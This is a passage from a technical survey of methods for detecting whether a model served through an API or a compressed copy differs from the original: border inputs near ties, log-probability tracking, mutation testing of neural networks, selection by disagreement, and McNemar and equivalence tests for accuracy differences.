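| MNIST (digits) | 0.0001 | 0.00% | 82% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0001 | 0.05% | 70% |
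| TinyImageNet | 0.0001 | 1.47% | 22% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.001 | 2.12% | 56% |

### Why a tie is so sensitive at low temperature

A tester can't adjust text in small steps like pixels, and many language models are available only through services that keep the weights secret. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) showed that a tester can find border inputs for such models by trying out inputs, and explained mathematically why border inputs are so sensitive.

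Their analysis covers the first token of a reply. The service divides the logits by a number τ, the temperature, before it applies the softmax function and draws a token at random. A tester sends the same input n times before and after a possible weight change and compares the tokens. How well any test can do depends on the signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the movement of the token probabilities with the randomness of the draws:

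SNR²(h) = (1/τ²) · hᵀJᵀ Σ(p) J h

- h is the direction of the weight change, a list of numbers with length 1.
- J is the Jacobian of the logits, so Jh gives the speed at which each logit moves as the weights move in that direction.
- Σ(p) is the table diag(p) − ppᵀ, computed from the token probabilities p. It turns the expression into the variance of the logit movements, weighted by p. A movement that all the tokens share cancels out, and tokens with almost no probability barely count.
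- 1/τ² appears because dividing the logits by a small temperature magnifies their movements.

For a weight change of size ε, the best test with n samples and a 5% false-alarm rate misses the change with probability about Φ(1.645 − ε · √n · SNR). Lowering the miss rate to 5% as well takes n ≈ 10.8 / (ε · SNR)² samples, so doubling the SNR cuts the number of samples needed to a quarter.

Lowering the temperature τ raises 1/τ² but also concentrates the probability on the top token, which shrinks the variance. With only two candidate tokens, the variance is p(1 − p) times the square of the speed at which the margin moves. The table gives SNR² when that speed is 1.

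| Margin (nats) | τ = 1 | τ = 0.25 | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 4 | 25 | 2,500 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 1.7 | 0.67 | practically 0 |
| 3 | 0.045 | 0.0001 | practically 0 | practically 0 |

Suppose a weight change moves the margin by 0.1 nat. At a temperature of 1, a tester needs about 24,000 samples to detect the change on an input with a margin of 3 nats, and about 4,300 on a tied input. Lowering the temperature to 0.1 reduces the number needed on the tied input to about 43.

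Chauvin and colleagues proved that this split holds in general as the temperature approaches zero. If the highest logit exceeds the next by Δ, every other token is at most exp(−Δ/τ) times as probable as the top one. The variance shrinks at least that fast, which is faster than 1/τ² grows, so the SNR falls to zero. If two or more tokens tie for the highest logit, their probabilities become equal in the limit and the variance approaches a fixed value. The SNR then grows to infinity because of the factor 1/τ².

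The second half of the theorem requires the weight change to move the tied logits by different amounts. Almost every direction of change does, because changes to the last layer's weights can move each logit separately. A model at a tie returns each of the tied tokens some of the time, and even a tiny weight change makes it return only one of them.

Real services differ from this picture because their numerical precision is limited and their rounding varies between runs. Exact ties would almost never occur if logits could take any value, and Chauvin and colleagues attribute the many ties they observed to these two effects. The varying rounding also keeps the sensitivity finite. If rounding already moves the margin by 0.01 nat from run to run, a weight change that moves it by 0.0001 nat hardly alters how often each token appears.

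### Finding border inputs without access to the model

Chauvin and colleagues search for these inputs using only the model's replies. They send very short inputs, usually a single token, three times each at the lowest temperature the service allows, and keep every input that produces more than one distinct reply.

Taking three samples per candidate is a compromise between detecting border inputs and limiting requests. If an input gives two tokens equally often, the probability of seeing both is 50% with two samples, 75% with three and 87.5% with four. But most inputs always give the same token, and extra samples on those are wasted. If 1% of candidates are border inputs, finding one takes about 400 requests on average with two samples per candidate, 399 with three and 456 with four. Three samples always require slightly fewer requests than two, and four require fewer than three only if more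 than 75% of candidates are border inputs.

After finding some border inputs, the tester sends each one 50 more times and records which tokens appear. This record is the reference for later checks.

### Testing for a later change

In the simplest version of the test, the tester sends the border inputs again and reports a change if any token appears in only one of the two sets of replies. If k tokens tie and each is equally likely, the false-alarm probability for one input is at most

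k(1 − 1/k)ⁿ¹ + k(1 − 1/k)ⁿ²

where n₁ is the number of reference samples and n₂ the number of new ones. If the change makes the model settle on one of the k tokens, the test misses it with a probability of at most k⁻ⁿ¹. With two tied tokens and 50 reference samples, that is practically zero.

False alarms are the harder problem. With two tied tokens and three new samples, an unchanged model has a 25% chance of returning the same token all three times, which the test would report as a change. With five such inputs, the chance of at least one false alarm is 76%. Taking ten new samples per input would reduce it to about 1%, but would require more than three times as many samples.

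In their experiments, Chauvin and colleagues instead calculated the total variation between the old and new replies for each input and averaged it over five inputs. If a tied model settles on one token, total variation is 0.5. An unchanged model with evenly split ties reaches that average only if all five inputs each give three identical tokens, which has a probability of about 0.1%. At that rate, a tester who checks every hour would still get about nine false alarms a year. In practice, ten samples from each of five inputs detected more changes than 50 samples from one.

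### Results on altered models and live services

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) introduced TinyChange, a benchmark of slightly altered language models. The alterations are fine-tuning, pruning and random noise, each in steps from very small to large. The 2026 study applied them to nine models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. It measured success by the AUC, the probability that a test scores a randomly chosen comparison with an altered model higher than one with an unaltered model. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1.

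Each model had between 105 and 1,182 border inputs among 20,000 short inputs. With five border inputs and three samples per input, the method had an AUC of 0.9. Hourly checks would cost $2.20 a year at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices. The next best method that reads only the replies had an AUC of 0.61 at that cost and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. The border input method could also detect a single step of fine-tuning on one example, with an AUC of 0.87.

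Chauvin and colleagues also searched for border inputs on 131 live endpoints, each one model served by one provider. The endpoints covered 78 models and 34 providers, all at the cheaper end of the market.

| Search | At least one border input | At least five |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 inputs per endpoint | 73% | 66% |
| 2,000 inputs per endpoint | 76% | 69% |
| 2,000 inputs, including models that must reason first | 78% | 69% |

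The search failed on 29 endpoints. Two of them, which served OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models on Amazon Bedrock, hid the model's reasoning and therefore its first token. The other 27 gave no varying replies in about 6,000 requests. The result depended on the provider as well as the model. For Llama 3.1 8B, the search found border inputs on the endpoints of Novita and DeepInfra but not on those of Cerebras and SambaNova. A service whose arithmetic is the same on every run would return the same token each time at temperature zero, even at an exact tie, so more reproducible services may be harder to monitor with this method.

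The search for border inputs also has to be repeated for each model. A border input on one endpoint had 2.4 times the usual odds of being one on another provider's endpoint for the same model, but only 1.07 times the usual odds on an endpoint for a different model.

Chauvin and colleagues looked for changes over time in an earlier set of 93 endpoints, 53 of which had at least one border input. They checked these once a day for 23 days and counted a change only if average total variation stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four. Hourly checks would have cost an average of $0.52 per endpoint per year, and the initial search cost less than a cent.

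Eight endpoints met this condition. The provider Together AI confirmed one of the changes in its public changelog. It had started sending requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a newer model with 14 billion parameters, and most tests would have detected a swap to a different model. Nobody outside the companies knows what happened at most of the other endpoints, or how many changes the method missed, so the evidence that border inputs detect small weight changes comes from TinyChange.

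### Reading the log probabilities

Some services return the log probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the reply. These values change whenever the logits do, so the tester doesn't need an input that produces a tie between tokens. Reading them follows Langdon's advice to check close to the fault, because it bypasses the choice of a single token.

Chauvin and colleagues (2025) used this in a method they call log-probability tracking. They send the letter "x", ask for one token, and record the 5 to 20 log probabilities the service returns. They do this ten times before a possible change and ten times after, then average each token's values in each group and measure how far the averages moved. Next, they repeatedly shuffle all 20 replies at random into two groups and measure the distance between the groups each time. If few shuffles give a distance as large as the original one, rounding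 differences between requests are unlikely to explain it.

The table gives results from the first version of TinyChange, which used five models. Costs are for hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices.

| Method | Data per request | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions from MMLU | right or wrong | 0.878 | $332 |
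| Model equality testing | replies of up to 50 tokens | 0.670 | $146 |

The first two methods clearly differ in cost, but their confidence intervals overlap, so the difference in accuracy is uncertain. All three methods had trouble with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which fine-tunes a model through small added tables of weights. One LoRA step moved the weights of a small Qwen model about 1/3,000 as far as one step of ordinary fine-tuning.

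The main drawback is that the method needs log probabilities, which only 23% of the endpoints that answered returned. Providers can also block the method by refusing requests for very short replies. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens for its GPT-4.1 models on the gateway OpenRouter.

Chauvin and colleagues sent hourly requests to 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected models with openly published weights, which users might expect to be stable. The researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply, and two said they could not share details.

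### Comparing whole replies

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a test that compares whole replies to prompts the user chooses. These can be normal requests, unlike border inputs or the letter "x". The user collects replies from the service and from a trusted copy of the model at the same temperature. For each pair of replies to the same prompt, the test counts the positions where their tokens match. If the two sources are the same, replies from different sources should match as often as replies from one source. The test statistic is the average match within the first source, plus the average within the second, minus twice the average between them.

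Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts that each asked the model to continue a passage from Wikipedia. With ten replies per prompt and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test detected a typical change in 77.4% of trials. The changes included 4-bit and 8-bit rounding, as well as watermarking, in which a provider adds a statistical pattern to the text. The test was much worse at detecting a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. After one pass of fine-tuning on 1,000 examples of computer code, it detected the change more than half the time, even though the prompts had nothing to do with code.

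In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints that served Llama models, spending less than $1 on each. Eleven gave replies that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Some of these differed more than a completely different model would have.

Model equality testing did badly on TinyChange partly because it samples at a temperature of 1, where the randomness of the replies hides small shifts. In the 2026 study, it ran at temperature zero and reached an AUC of up to 0.88, although the models and settings also differed. But for a user who runs the model at a temperature of 1, the replies at that temperature are what matter.

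### Harmless changes also cause alarms

An alarm from any of these tests shows that something has changed, but not whether the change is harmful. He and colleagues acknowledge that sensitive samples can't distinguish tampering from a legitimate update. Log-probability tracking can't distinguish a change in the weights from a change in hardware or software. In one of the 37 suspected changes, the text of the returned tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because the provider made a superficial change to how it converts tokens to text.

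The number of specially chosen inputs that flip is also a poor estimate of how often answers will change in normal use. In Le Merrer and Trédan's simplest network, retraining flipped half of the specially chosen images but only about 1% of ordinary ones. At a border input, the model's top tokens were already roughly tied, so a change that favors one of them makes the answer neither better nor worse.

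Other researchers have designed tests that ignore small changes and react only when a provider substitutes a different model. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, ask about facts at the edge of a model's knowledge and choose questions that it reliably answers the same way, even if wrongly. Their test detected all 155 substitutions they tried and raised no false alarm in 16 comparisons of a model with itself. *API-TAIL* (2026) addresses providers that send only some requests to a cheaper model. It first corrects for any shift that affects all the replies, such as one caused by a different temperature, and then counts the replies that are still very improbable for the advertised model.

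In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask a model to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colours, and compare how often it picks each option. A test with five such questions and 250 requests cost between $0.003 and $0.048. Some models failed when only their settings had changed, and the test can't identify the cause of a failure. A test that accepts ordinary variation in how a provider runs a model, though, may also accept slightly altered weights.

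A dishonest provider could also try to recognize the test inputs and send only those to the original model. He et al. kept their sensitive samples close to natural images for this reason. Single-token prompts that arrive every hour are much easier to recognize.

Chauvin and colleagues propose using cheap, frequent checks to decide when to run a more expensive investigation. If a check detects a change, the tester would compare the old and new versions on the tasks that users care about. This requires stored replies from the old version or a copy of it, because a service that has replaced a model may no longer offer the original.

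## Checking whether a test set can tell models apart

Two versions of a model can get the same score because they behave alike or because the test items are too easy to separate them. Mutation testing helps decide which explanation is right by measuring how well the test set detects small changes. A tester makes many slightly altered copies of a system, called mutants, runs the test set on each, and counts how many the test set distinguishes from the original.

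### Mutation testing in conventional software

In ordinary programs, rules called mutation operators make the changes, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus sign. The tester keeps only the tests that the original program passes. A test detects (or "kills") a mutant if the mutant fails it, and the mutation score is the fraction of mutants that the tests detect.

Suppose a tester makes 40 mutants of a model. A random test set detects 12 of them, so its score is 30%. The tester then adds items on which the model is less certain, and the larger set detects 30, or 75%. If 4 of the 10 remaining mutants compute exactly the same function as the original, no test could detect them. Counting only the other 36 mutants raises the scores to 33% and 83%.

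The 75% may still be too high. If the tester picked the new items because they detect these 40 mutants, the items may be worse at detecting other changes, so the tester needs to check them on fresh mutants. The strength of the mutations also matters, because detecting only mutants with half the original's accuracy is little evidence that a test set can detect the effects of 8-bit rounding.

Surviving mutants are common in conventional software. In *Software Mutational Robustness*, Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012) randomly deleted, copied and swapped pieces of code in 22 programs. On average, 36.8% of the altered programs still passed all their tests. Some computed the same function as the original, and others computed a different but also correct function. For example, two programs might correctly find the smallest of three numbers, one by comparing them and the other by sorting the list,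 yet they can give different answers for a list of four. Schulte and colleagues point out that a test set that detects every such mutant would reject correct programs.

*Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) notes that no procedure can decide, for all programs, whether a mutant is equivalent to the original. A score of 100% is therefore an unreliable target. Recent work tries to make surviving mutants more informative. In *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026), a language model reads the existing tests and writes a faulty program. If this mutant passes those tests, a larger set of tests shows whether it reveals a serious gap in them.

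### Mutants of neural networks

*DeepMutation* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) adapted mutation testing to neural networks, using 16 operators. Eight change the training data or program, for example by mislabelling images or removing a layer, before a new network is trained. The other eight edit a trained network directly. They add Gaussian noise to weights, shuffle a unit's incoming weights, block a unit, invert its activation, exchange two units' roles, or alter whole layers.

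A mutant usually counts as detected if it gets at least one item wrong that the original got right. Almost any mutant does so on a large test set, so the score would be close to 100% whether the test set is good or bad. Ma and colleagues instead count combinations of a mutant and a class. With 40 mutants of a digit classifier and ten digits, there are 400 combinations. A combination counts toward the score if the mutant misclassifies at least one image of that digit that the original classified correctly. They also discard mutants with an error rate above 20%, because these differ too much from the original.

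Ma and colleagues compared balanced samples of images with samples drawn mostly from one class. The balanced samples always scored higher, as expected, because the score counts classes. For a classifier of small photographs, retrained mutants misclassified 17.2% of the images in a balanced sample of 1,000 test images, but only 3.8% in one of 5,000 training images. The original classifier had correctly classified 97.1% of all training images and 78.3% of all test images, so the test images probably lay closer to its decision boundary, where its answer changes from one class to another. Ma and colleagues expect inputs near this boundary to detect the most mutants.

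### Why detection has to be statistical

Some of those errors may not come from the mutations. Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that retraining an unchanged program can produce a network that gives some different answers, even with the same starting weights and data order. Under the one-item rule, a retrained network with no mutation would almost certainly count as a detected mutant.

In *DeepCrime*, Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella (2021) train the original program and the mutated program 20 times each and compare the two groups of accuracies. They count a mutant as detected if the difference is statistically significant (p below 0.05) and Cohen's d, the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups, is at least 0.5.

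Suppose each group has 20 networks and a standard deviation of 0.10 points, and the original networks average 99.00%. If the mutants average 98.93%, d is 0.7 and a t-test gives p ≈ 0.03, so the test set detects the mutation. If they average 98.95%, d is 0.5 but p is about 0.12, so it does not. Significance is the stricter condition here because it requires a d of about 0.64.

The operators in *DeepCrime* come from three studies of real bugs in machine learning programs. Humbatova and colleagues derived 35 operators and implemented 24, including removing training data, lowering the learning rate and changing an activation function. Many have an adjustable strength, and a search finds the weakest setting that a test set can detect. Suppose the training data can detect the removal of 5% to 99% of the training items, but the test set can detect only the removal of 25% to 99%. The mutation score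 is the ratio of these ranges, 74/94, or 79%.

They compared full test sets with weaker ones. For the two classifiers, the weak set contained only inputs on which the original model had a confidence of 1. For the two systems that predict a number, the weak set contained inputs on which the loss varied most between retrained copies. The table also includes scores from DeepMutation++, a later version of DeepMutation that edits trained weights.

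| System | *DeepCrime*, weak set | *DeepCrime*, full set | DeepMutation++, weak set | DeepMutation++, full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier | 11.9% | 100% | 5.1% | 5.9% |
| Speaker recognition | 46.8% | 85.0% | 6.2% | 8.5% |
| Steering a simulated car | 0% | 77.0% | 19.1% | 19.8% |
| Gaze direction | 62.2% | 92.5% | 27.7% | 33.4% |

The weak digit set contained 4,813 of the 10,000 test images but lost most of the full set's ability to detect mutants. Even a large number of items that the model answers with complete confidence therefore contributes little to telling models apart.

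The differences are smaller for DeepMutation++ partly because of its formula, which takes the share of mutants that each input detects and averages it over the inputs, so the score behaves like an error rate. The score in *DeepCrime* describes what the whole test set can detect. The table does not show that mutants with edited weights are useless for judging a test set.

Editing weights also avoids the randomness of retraining. If the arithmetic is exactly repeatable, one changed answer proves that the edited model differs from the original. Random sampling and varying batch sizes can make answers change by chance, so the tester should also run the unchanged model several times. If the detection rule reports a change in 2 of 20 such runs, about 10% of equivalent mutants would also count as detected.

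### Mutants that no test can detect

Swapping two hidden units in the same layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves a network's function unchanged. The next layer adds up the same products in a different order, so only rounding can alter the result. A layer with ten units has 3,628,800 possible orders. Rescaling a ReLU network's weights can also leave its function unchanged. Mutants that compute the same function as the original lower the mutation score of every test set equally, and better test items can't undo this.

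Humbatova and colleagues treat a mutant as probably equivalent if even the training data does not detect it, because they assume a model is most sensitive to the data it learned from. In one later experiment, a weak set of digit images missed 71 mutants, and this rule excluded 52 of them.

Some of the excluded mutants may really behave differently from the original network. Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025), in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, describe networks that had overfitted so severely that their accuracy hardly varied. The statistical test then missed differences in behaviour, so *DeepCrime* discarded many candidate mutants. Leaving these out of the count makes a test set look better at telling models apart than it is.

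### Generating the missing test inputs

When a test set misses a mutant, researchers can search for inputs that detect it. *DeepMetis* (Riccio, Humbatova and colleagues, 2021) started from digit images, converted each one to an outline, and shifted points on the outline so that the result still looked like handwriting. The search favours images that the original model classifies correctly but on which the mutant's confidence in the correct digit is only slightly above, or already below, its confidence in another digit. It adds up this gap over five retrained copies of the mutant, so that the images don't depend on an accident in a single training run. It also favours images that differ from those already found.

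The search raised the average mutation score from 2% to 89% for the digit classifier and from 29% to 68% for the gaze system. It needed an average of 19 new images per mutant for digits and 517 for gaze. Using five copies of each mutant instead of one made little difference for digits but raised the gaze score from 40% to 68%.

Riccio and colleagues also left out one mutant at a time and generated inputs from mutants made by other operators. The enlarged test sets detected the unseen mutant in 82% of runs on average, which is better evidence that the new inputs are useful in general. However, the starting sets were artificially weak, and the full test sets had already scored 100% and 92.5%. The experiment therefore shows that the search can improve a weak test set, but gives little evidence that it can improve a good one.

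### Whether mutants resemble real changes

A high mutation score is useful only if tests that detect mutants also detect the changes a tester cares about. In a 2025 study, Ahmed and colleagues compared mutants with 86 real bugs in machine learning programs. For most operators that retrain the network, more than half of the detections typically came from inputs that also revealed the real bug. For the best operators that edit weights, the share was about half. Retrained mutants had the highest median share for 56 of the 86 bugs, including ties.

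Retraining is slow. In one comparison on a small digit classifier, mutation analysis took more than 123 hours with retraining and less than 49 minutes with edited weights. *TensorMutation* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2026) tries to combine the advantages of both methods by training a second network on pairs of original and mutated models. This network predicts how a training fault would have changed the weights, and the tester applies the predicted change without retraining. The full collection had 25,252 pairs from 71 programs, including nine programs held out for testing.

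They tested this on 12 real faults by measuring the overlap between the inputs that detected a mutant and those that detected the fault. A value of 1 means that the same inputs detected both.

| How the mutants were made | Median overlap with the real fault |
|---|---|
| Predicted weight changes | 0.181 |
| Retraining (*DeepCrime*) | 0.130 |
| Random weight changes of the same size as predicted | 0.117 |
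| Edited weights (DeepMutation++) | 0.058 |

Only the advantage over DeepMutation++ was statistically significant. All four values are low, so a mutant is a poor substitute for any particular training bug.

A tester comparing compressed models can avoid much of this problem by applying the relevant changes, which are rounding, pruning and further training, directly to the model. Copies rounded to 8, 6, 4 and 3 bits make better mutants for this purpose than copies trained on mislabelled data.

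### Choosing inputs by disagreement

Mutation testing helps a tester prepare for changes that haven't happened yet. Once both versions of a model exist, the tester can search for inputs on which they disagree. Running the models costs little compared with paying people to label the answers, so the search can cover a large unlabelled collection.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *I Am Going MAD*, call their version of this a maximum discrepancy competition. They collected 168,000 photographs from Flickr and ran eleven image classifiers on them. For each pair of classifiers, they selected the k images on which the two answers differed most, using only images where both classifiers had a confidence of at least 0.8. They measured the difference with WordNet, a database that arranges words from general to specific. Mistaking a chihuahua for another breed of dog counts as a small difference,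 and mistaking it for a watermelon counts as a large one.

People then answered two yes-or-no questions about each image, one for each classifier's answer. If only one answer is right, the image counts against the classifier that gave the wrong one. Both answers can also be wrong, or both right if the photograph shows two objects. With m classifiers, the method needs labels for at most m(m − 1)k/2 images, however large the collection is. If k is 30, eleven classifiers need at most 1,650 labeled images. The method separated two classifiers, VGG16BN and ResNet34, that had nearly the same accuracy on the standard test images.

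In *Controversial Stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020) constructed images instead of searching for them. They adjusted an image until two classifiers confidently labeled it as different digits, then asked people which digits they saw.

Blagojevich and Sunderland found that a model and its compressed copy rarely disagree confidently. A tester comparing the two would need a very large collection of items or a lower confidence threshold. With a lower threshold, more of the selected items would be near-ties, where a changed answer is weaker evidence about quality.

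Researchers have also applied the method to language models. *Sample-Efficient Human Evaluation of Large Language Models via Maximum Discrepancy Competition* (2024) used it to choose which replies from eight models people should compare, and *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) extended it to models that score replies. For free text, the method needs to measure differences in meaning, because compression changes the wording of most replies and a search for any difference in wording would select nearly all of them.

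Selecting images by disagreement also misses errors that two models share. On ImageNet-A, a collection of 7,500 photographs that are hard for classifiers, VGG16BN and ResNet34 gave the same wrong answer on 3,149. Selection by disagreement would include none of these, so it can rank two models but can't measure how good either one is.

### Getting rates from disagreements

A test set made up only of questions on which two versions disagree exaggerates how often they differ. Suppose a tester runs both versions on 100,000 questions that represent normal use, and the versions disagree on 2,000 of them, a flip rate of 2%. If the tester then selects 200 of those 2,000 questions as a test set, the flip rate on that set is 100%.

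The tester can still use disagreements to estimate the difference in accuracy, because questions with the same answer from both versions add nothing to it. This requires a random choice from all 2,000 disagreements, not a choice of the most extreme ones. Suppose that among 200 randomly chosen disagreements the new version is right on 70, the old version on 90, and neither on 40. The estimated net accuracy difference is

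2% × (70 − 90)/200 = −0.2 percentage points

The estimated churn is 2% × 160/200 = 1.6%. The standard error of the net difference is about 0.13 points, so the loss could still be due to chance. Getting the same precision from randomly chosen questions would take about 10,000 labels, because the models would disagree on only about one in fifty.

The calculation works only if the 100,000 questions represent normal use. If they come mostly from one website or one kind of customer, the estimate applies only to similar questions. The calculation also doesn't give the accuracy of each version. The tester has to measure that on a random sample that includes questions where the versions agree.

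### Generated inputs near a decision boundary

Recent test generators control more precisely what changes in an input. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (Chen, Weissl and Stocco, 2026) presents Detect, which produces images with a generative network and varies one of the network's internal settings at a time. A setting may control glasses, eyebrows or lighting. Detect finds the settings that most affect the classifier's logit for its predicted class, and a vision-language model labels each one as relevant or irrelevant to the task. Detect then adjusts relevant features until the image lies near the decision boundary.

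Detect found that classifiers with high accuracy can depend on irrelevant features. For example, some changes to the eyebrows or the sunlight changed the answer of a classifier that detects glasses. Two versions of a model could also differ in how much they depend on such features while having the same accuracy, though the experiments compared different kinds of classifier, not altered versions of one.

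Generated text needs an additional check, because a small edit can change the correct answer. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) tested edits that were meant to preserve a text's meaning. Many unrestricted edits seemed to reveal failures, but most of them had changed the meaning, so counting them would have greatly overstated how fragile the models were. Edits written by a language model and checked for meaning took about 4.7 seconds each, compared with 0.22 seconds for edits made by fixed rules.

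*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) also checks edited problems before using them. It made 4,473 valid variants of 100 problems with numerical answers and gave them to four language models. Each model also answered every original problem three times, which gave the study a baseline to compare with that model's accuracy on the variants.

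Both studies changed the inputs and not the weights. If a model is easily confused on a prompt, its answer to that prompt is probably also sensitive to small weight changes, because changing either the input or the weights can close a small score margin. The evidence for this is much stronger for image classifiers and inputs near a decision boundary than for generated prompts of normal length.

### Comparing values inside the network

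Comparing the two versions' activations, the numbers that each layer passes on, can reveal changes that don't show in the final answers. A similar method in software testing, called weak mutation, counts a mutant as detected when its internal state differs from the original program's, even if the output is the same. According to *TensorMutation*, Xue and colleagues have used weak mutation to reduce the work of mutation testing for neural networks.

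Whether a test set can tell two models apart depends on where in the network the tester compares them. In the small network worked by hand, the harmless change to unit a alters the sums before the ReLU on input (1, 1) but not the activations after it.

The size of an internal difference is a poor measure of its importance. On input (1, 1), the activation of unit b could double from 1.5 to 3 and the network would still choose answer 2. On the border input (1, 0), raising b from 0.5 to 0.51 breaks the tie. Labiosa and colleagues found a similar mismatch in the language-model adapters they tested.

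Comparing units one by one can also show a large difference between networks that compute the same function. If units a and b swap places along with their weights, the activations on input (1, 1) go from (0, 1.5) to (1.5, 0). The distance between these lists is 2.1, more than the length of either, but the logits are the same. Separately trained networks can have their units in any order, so a direct comparison between them means little. Ahmed and colleagues had to make sure that the units of each original and its mutant matched before comparing weights. Rounding, pruning and ordinary fine-tuning keep the units in place, so direct comparison is reasonable after them.

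Similar weight changes don't guarantee similar behaviour. In *TensorMutation*, predicted weight changes that were closer in direction to the real ones tended to reproduce their effects better, but the rank correlation between closeness in direction and accuracy of behaviour was only 0.24 to 0.34 within a typical program. Across the nine programs tested, those with more accurate predicted directions did not have more accurate behaviour.

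### Putting a test suite together

No single set of inputs can both estimate how often two versions differ and efficiently find rare differences. A practical test suite therefore has several parts, each with its own results.

| Part | How to choose the inputs | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Representative sample | At random from expected use | Accuracy, churn and flip rate |
| Rare but important cases | Extra items from each category | Gains and losses in each category |
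| Disagreements | At random from all disagreements in a large representative pool | Estimated net difference and churn |
| Extreme disagreements | The largest differences in the pool | Examples for people to inspect |
| Sensitive inputs | Border inputs and checked variants near a decision boundary | Whether anything changed |
| Internal comparison | A small set of ordinary inputs | The first layer that differs, and by how much |

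A single score averaged over all these items would be impossible to interpret. For instance, adding more border inputs would raise the flip rate even if neither version had changed.

Before relying on the suite, the tester can measure what it detects. They make copies of the original model with several strengths of rounding, pruning, noise and brief fine-tuning. They use half the copies to improve the suite and the other half to score it. They also run the unchanged model repeatedly to see how many detections are false alarms. The most useful result is the weakest change of each kind that the suite reliably detects. If it detects 4-bit rounding but misses 6-bit rounding, an unchanged score is little evidence against a change as small as 6-bit rounding.

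The representative sample and the rare cases can stay the same across versions, which keeps their results comparable. The tester has to select the items on which the models disagree again for each comparison, because items that separate the first two versions may not separate the second from the third.

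## How many test items are needed to call two versions equivalent

If a test finds no difference between two versions of a model, it may have had too few items. To call the versions equivalent, a tester needs evidence that any difference in accuracy is smaller than a tolerance set in advance. The number of items needed depends on that tolerance and on the churn between the versions.

### No detected difference is weak evidence

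A significance test measures how surprising the results would be if the true difference were zero. Results consistent with no difference may be equally consistent with a harmful loss. Suppose a new version is really 3 points less accurate, churn is 14% and the test has 200 items. A standard test at the 5% level would detect the loss only about one time in five.

Researchers in other fields often mistake a nonsignificant result for proof of no effect. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and almost all of them relied on a nonsignificant result.

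*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) compares two rules a company could use to decide whether to release a model. In its example, the new version scores 0.20 lower than the old one, the tolerance is 0.05 and the standard error is 0.10. A rule that releases the model unless the test detects harm would release it 56% of the time. A rule that requires evidence that the loss is within the tolerance would do so 0.08% of the time.

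The first rule also becomes easier to pass as the test gets noisier. In a simulation, Zhang and colleagues gave a model a loss just beyond the tolerance in one of 32 categories, with 512 examples per category. The model passed the first rule in 99.7% of trials and the second in 2.6%. With only one category, it passed the first rule in 92.7% of trials. Testing 32 categories raised the pass rate because the usual correction for multiple tests requires stronger evidence of harm to block a release.

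### McNemar's test

Items that both versions answer correctly, or both answer wrongly, don't show which version is more accurate. McNemar's test, from 1947, therefore uses only the items that changed. If b items went from right to wrong and c from wrong to right, the test statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c)

When the two versions are equally accurate, each changed item is as likely to be a gain as a loss. The statistic then exceeds 3.84 in about 5% of tests.

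*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) adapts the test to compressed language models. It calculates the exact probability of getting at least b losses in b + c coin tosses. Because this version tests only for losses, it is more sensitive to a loss than a test for changes in either direction.

Rounding Llama-3.1 8B's key-value cache and attention calculations to 8 bits lowered its accuracy by 0.79 points on 25,282 items. The probability of so large a loss by chance was about 0.00002. Another 8-bit version had almost the same churn, 8.7% compared with 9.0%, but its accuracy did not fall. In a 70-billion-parameter model, the statistical test detected a loss of only 0.3 points.

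This test can show that a version is worse. If a version passes, finding out how much worse it could still be requires a further calculation.

### Two one-sided tests

The calculation for equivalence comes from drug research, where a manufacturer may want to show that a cheaper drug works as well as an existing one. In the two one-sided tests procedure (TOST), the tester sets a tolerance m, then runs one test to rule out that the new version is worse by m or more and another to rule out that it is better by m or more. If both tests succeed at the 5% level, the tester can call the versions equivalent within m.

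Two versions pass both tests exactly when the 90% confidence interval for their net accuracy difference lies entirely between −m and +m. If their true difference is m or more, they pass at most 5% of the time.

The table shows the results of both methods for the 9-billion-parameter model, the smaller of the two that Blagojevich and Sunderland compressed. The counts are from their paper and cover 31,275 questions, and the last two columns are calculated from those counts.

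| Format | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | McNemar statistic | 90% interval for the net difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit (Q8_0) | 83 | 82 | 0.006 | −0.07 to +0.06 |
| 8-bit (FP8) | 193 | 129 | 12.7 | −0.30 to −0.11 |
| 4-bit (Q4_K_M) | 527 | 413 | 13.8 | −0.53 to −0.20 |
| 4-bit (NVFP4) | 769 | 472 | 71.1 | −1.13 to −0.76 |

The FP8 copy is measurably less accurate than the original but still equivalent to it within half a point. Both can be true because a large test can detect a loss too small to matter. The NVFP4 copy is equivalent within 2 points but not within 1.

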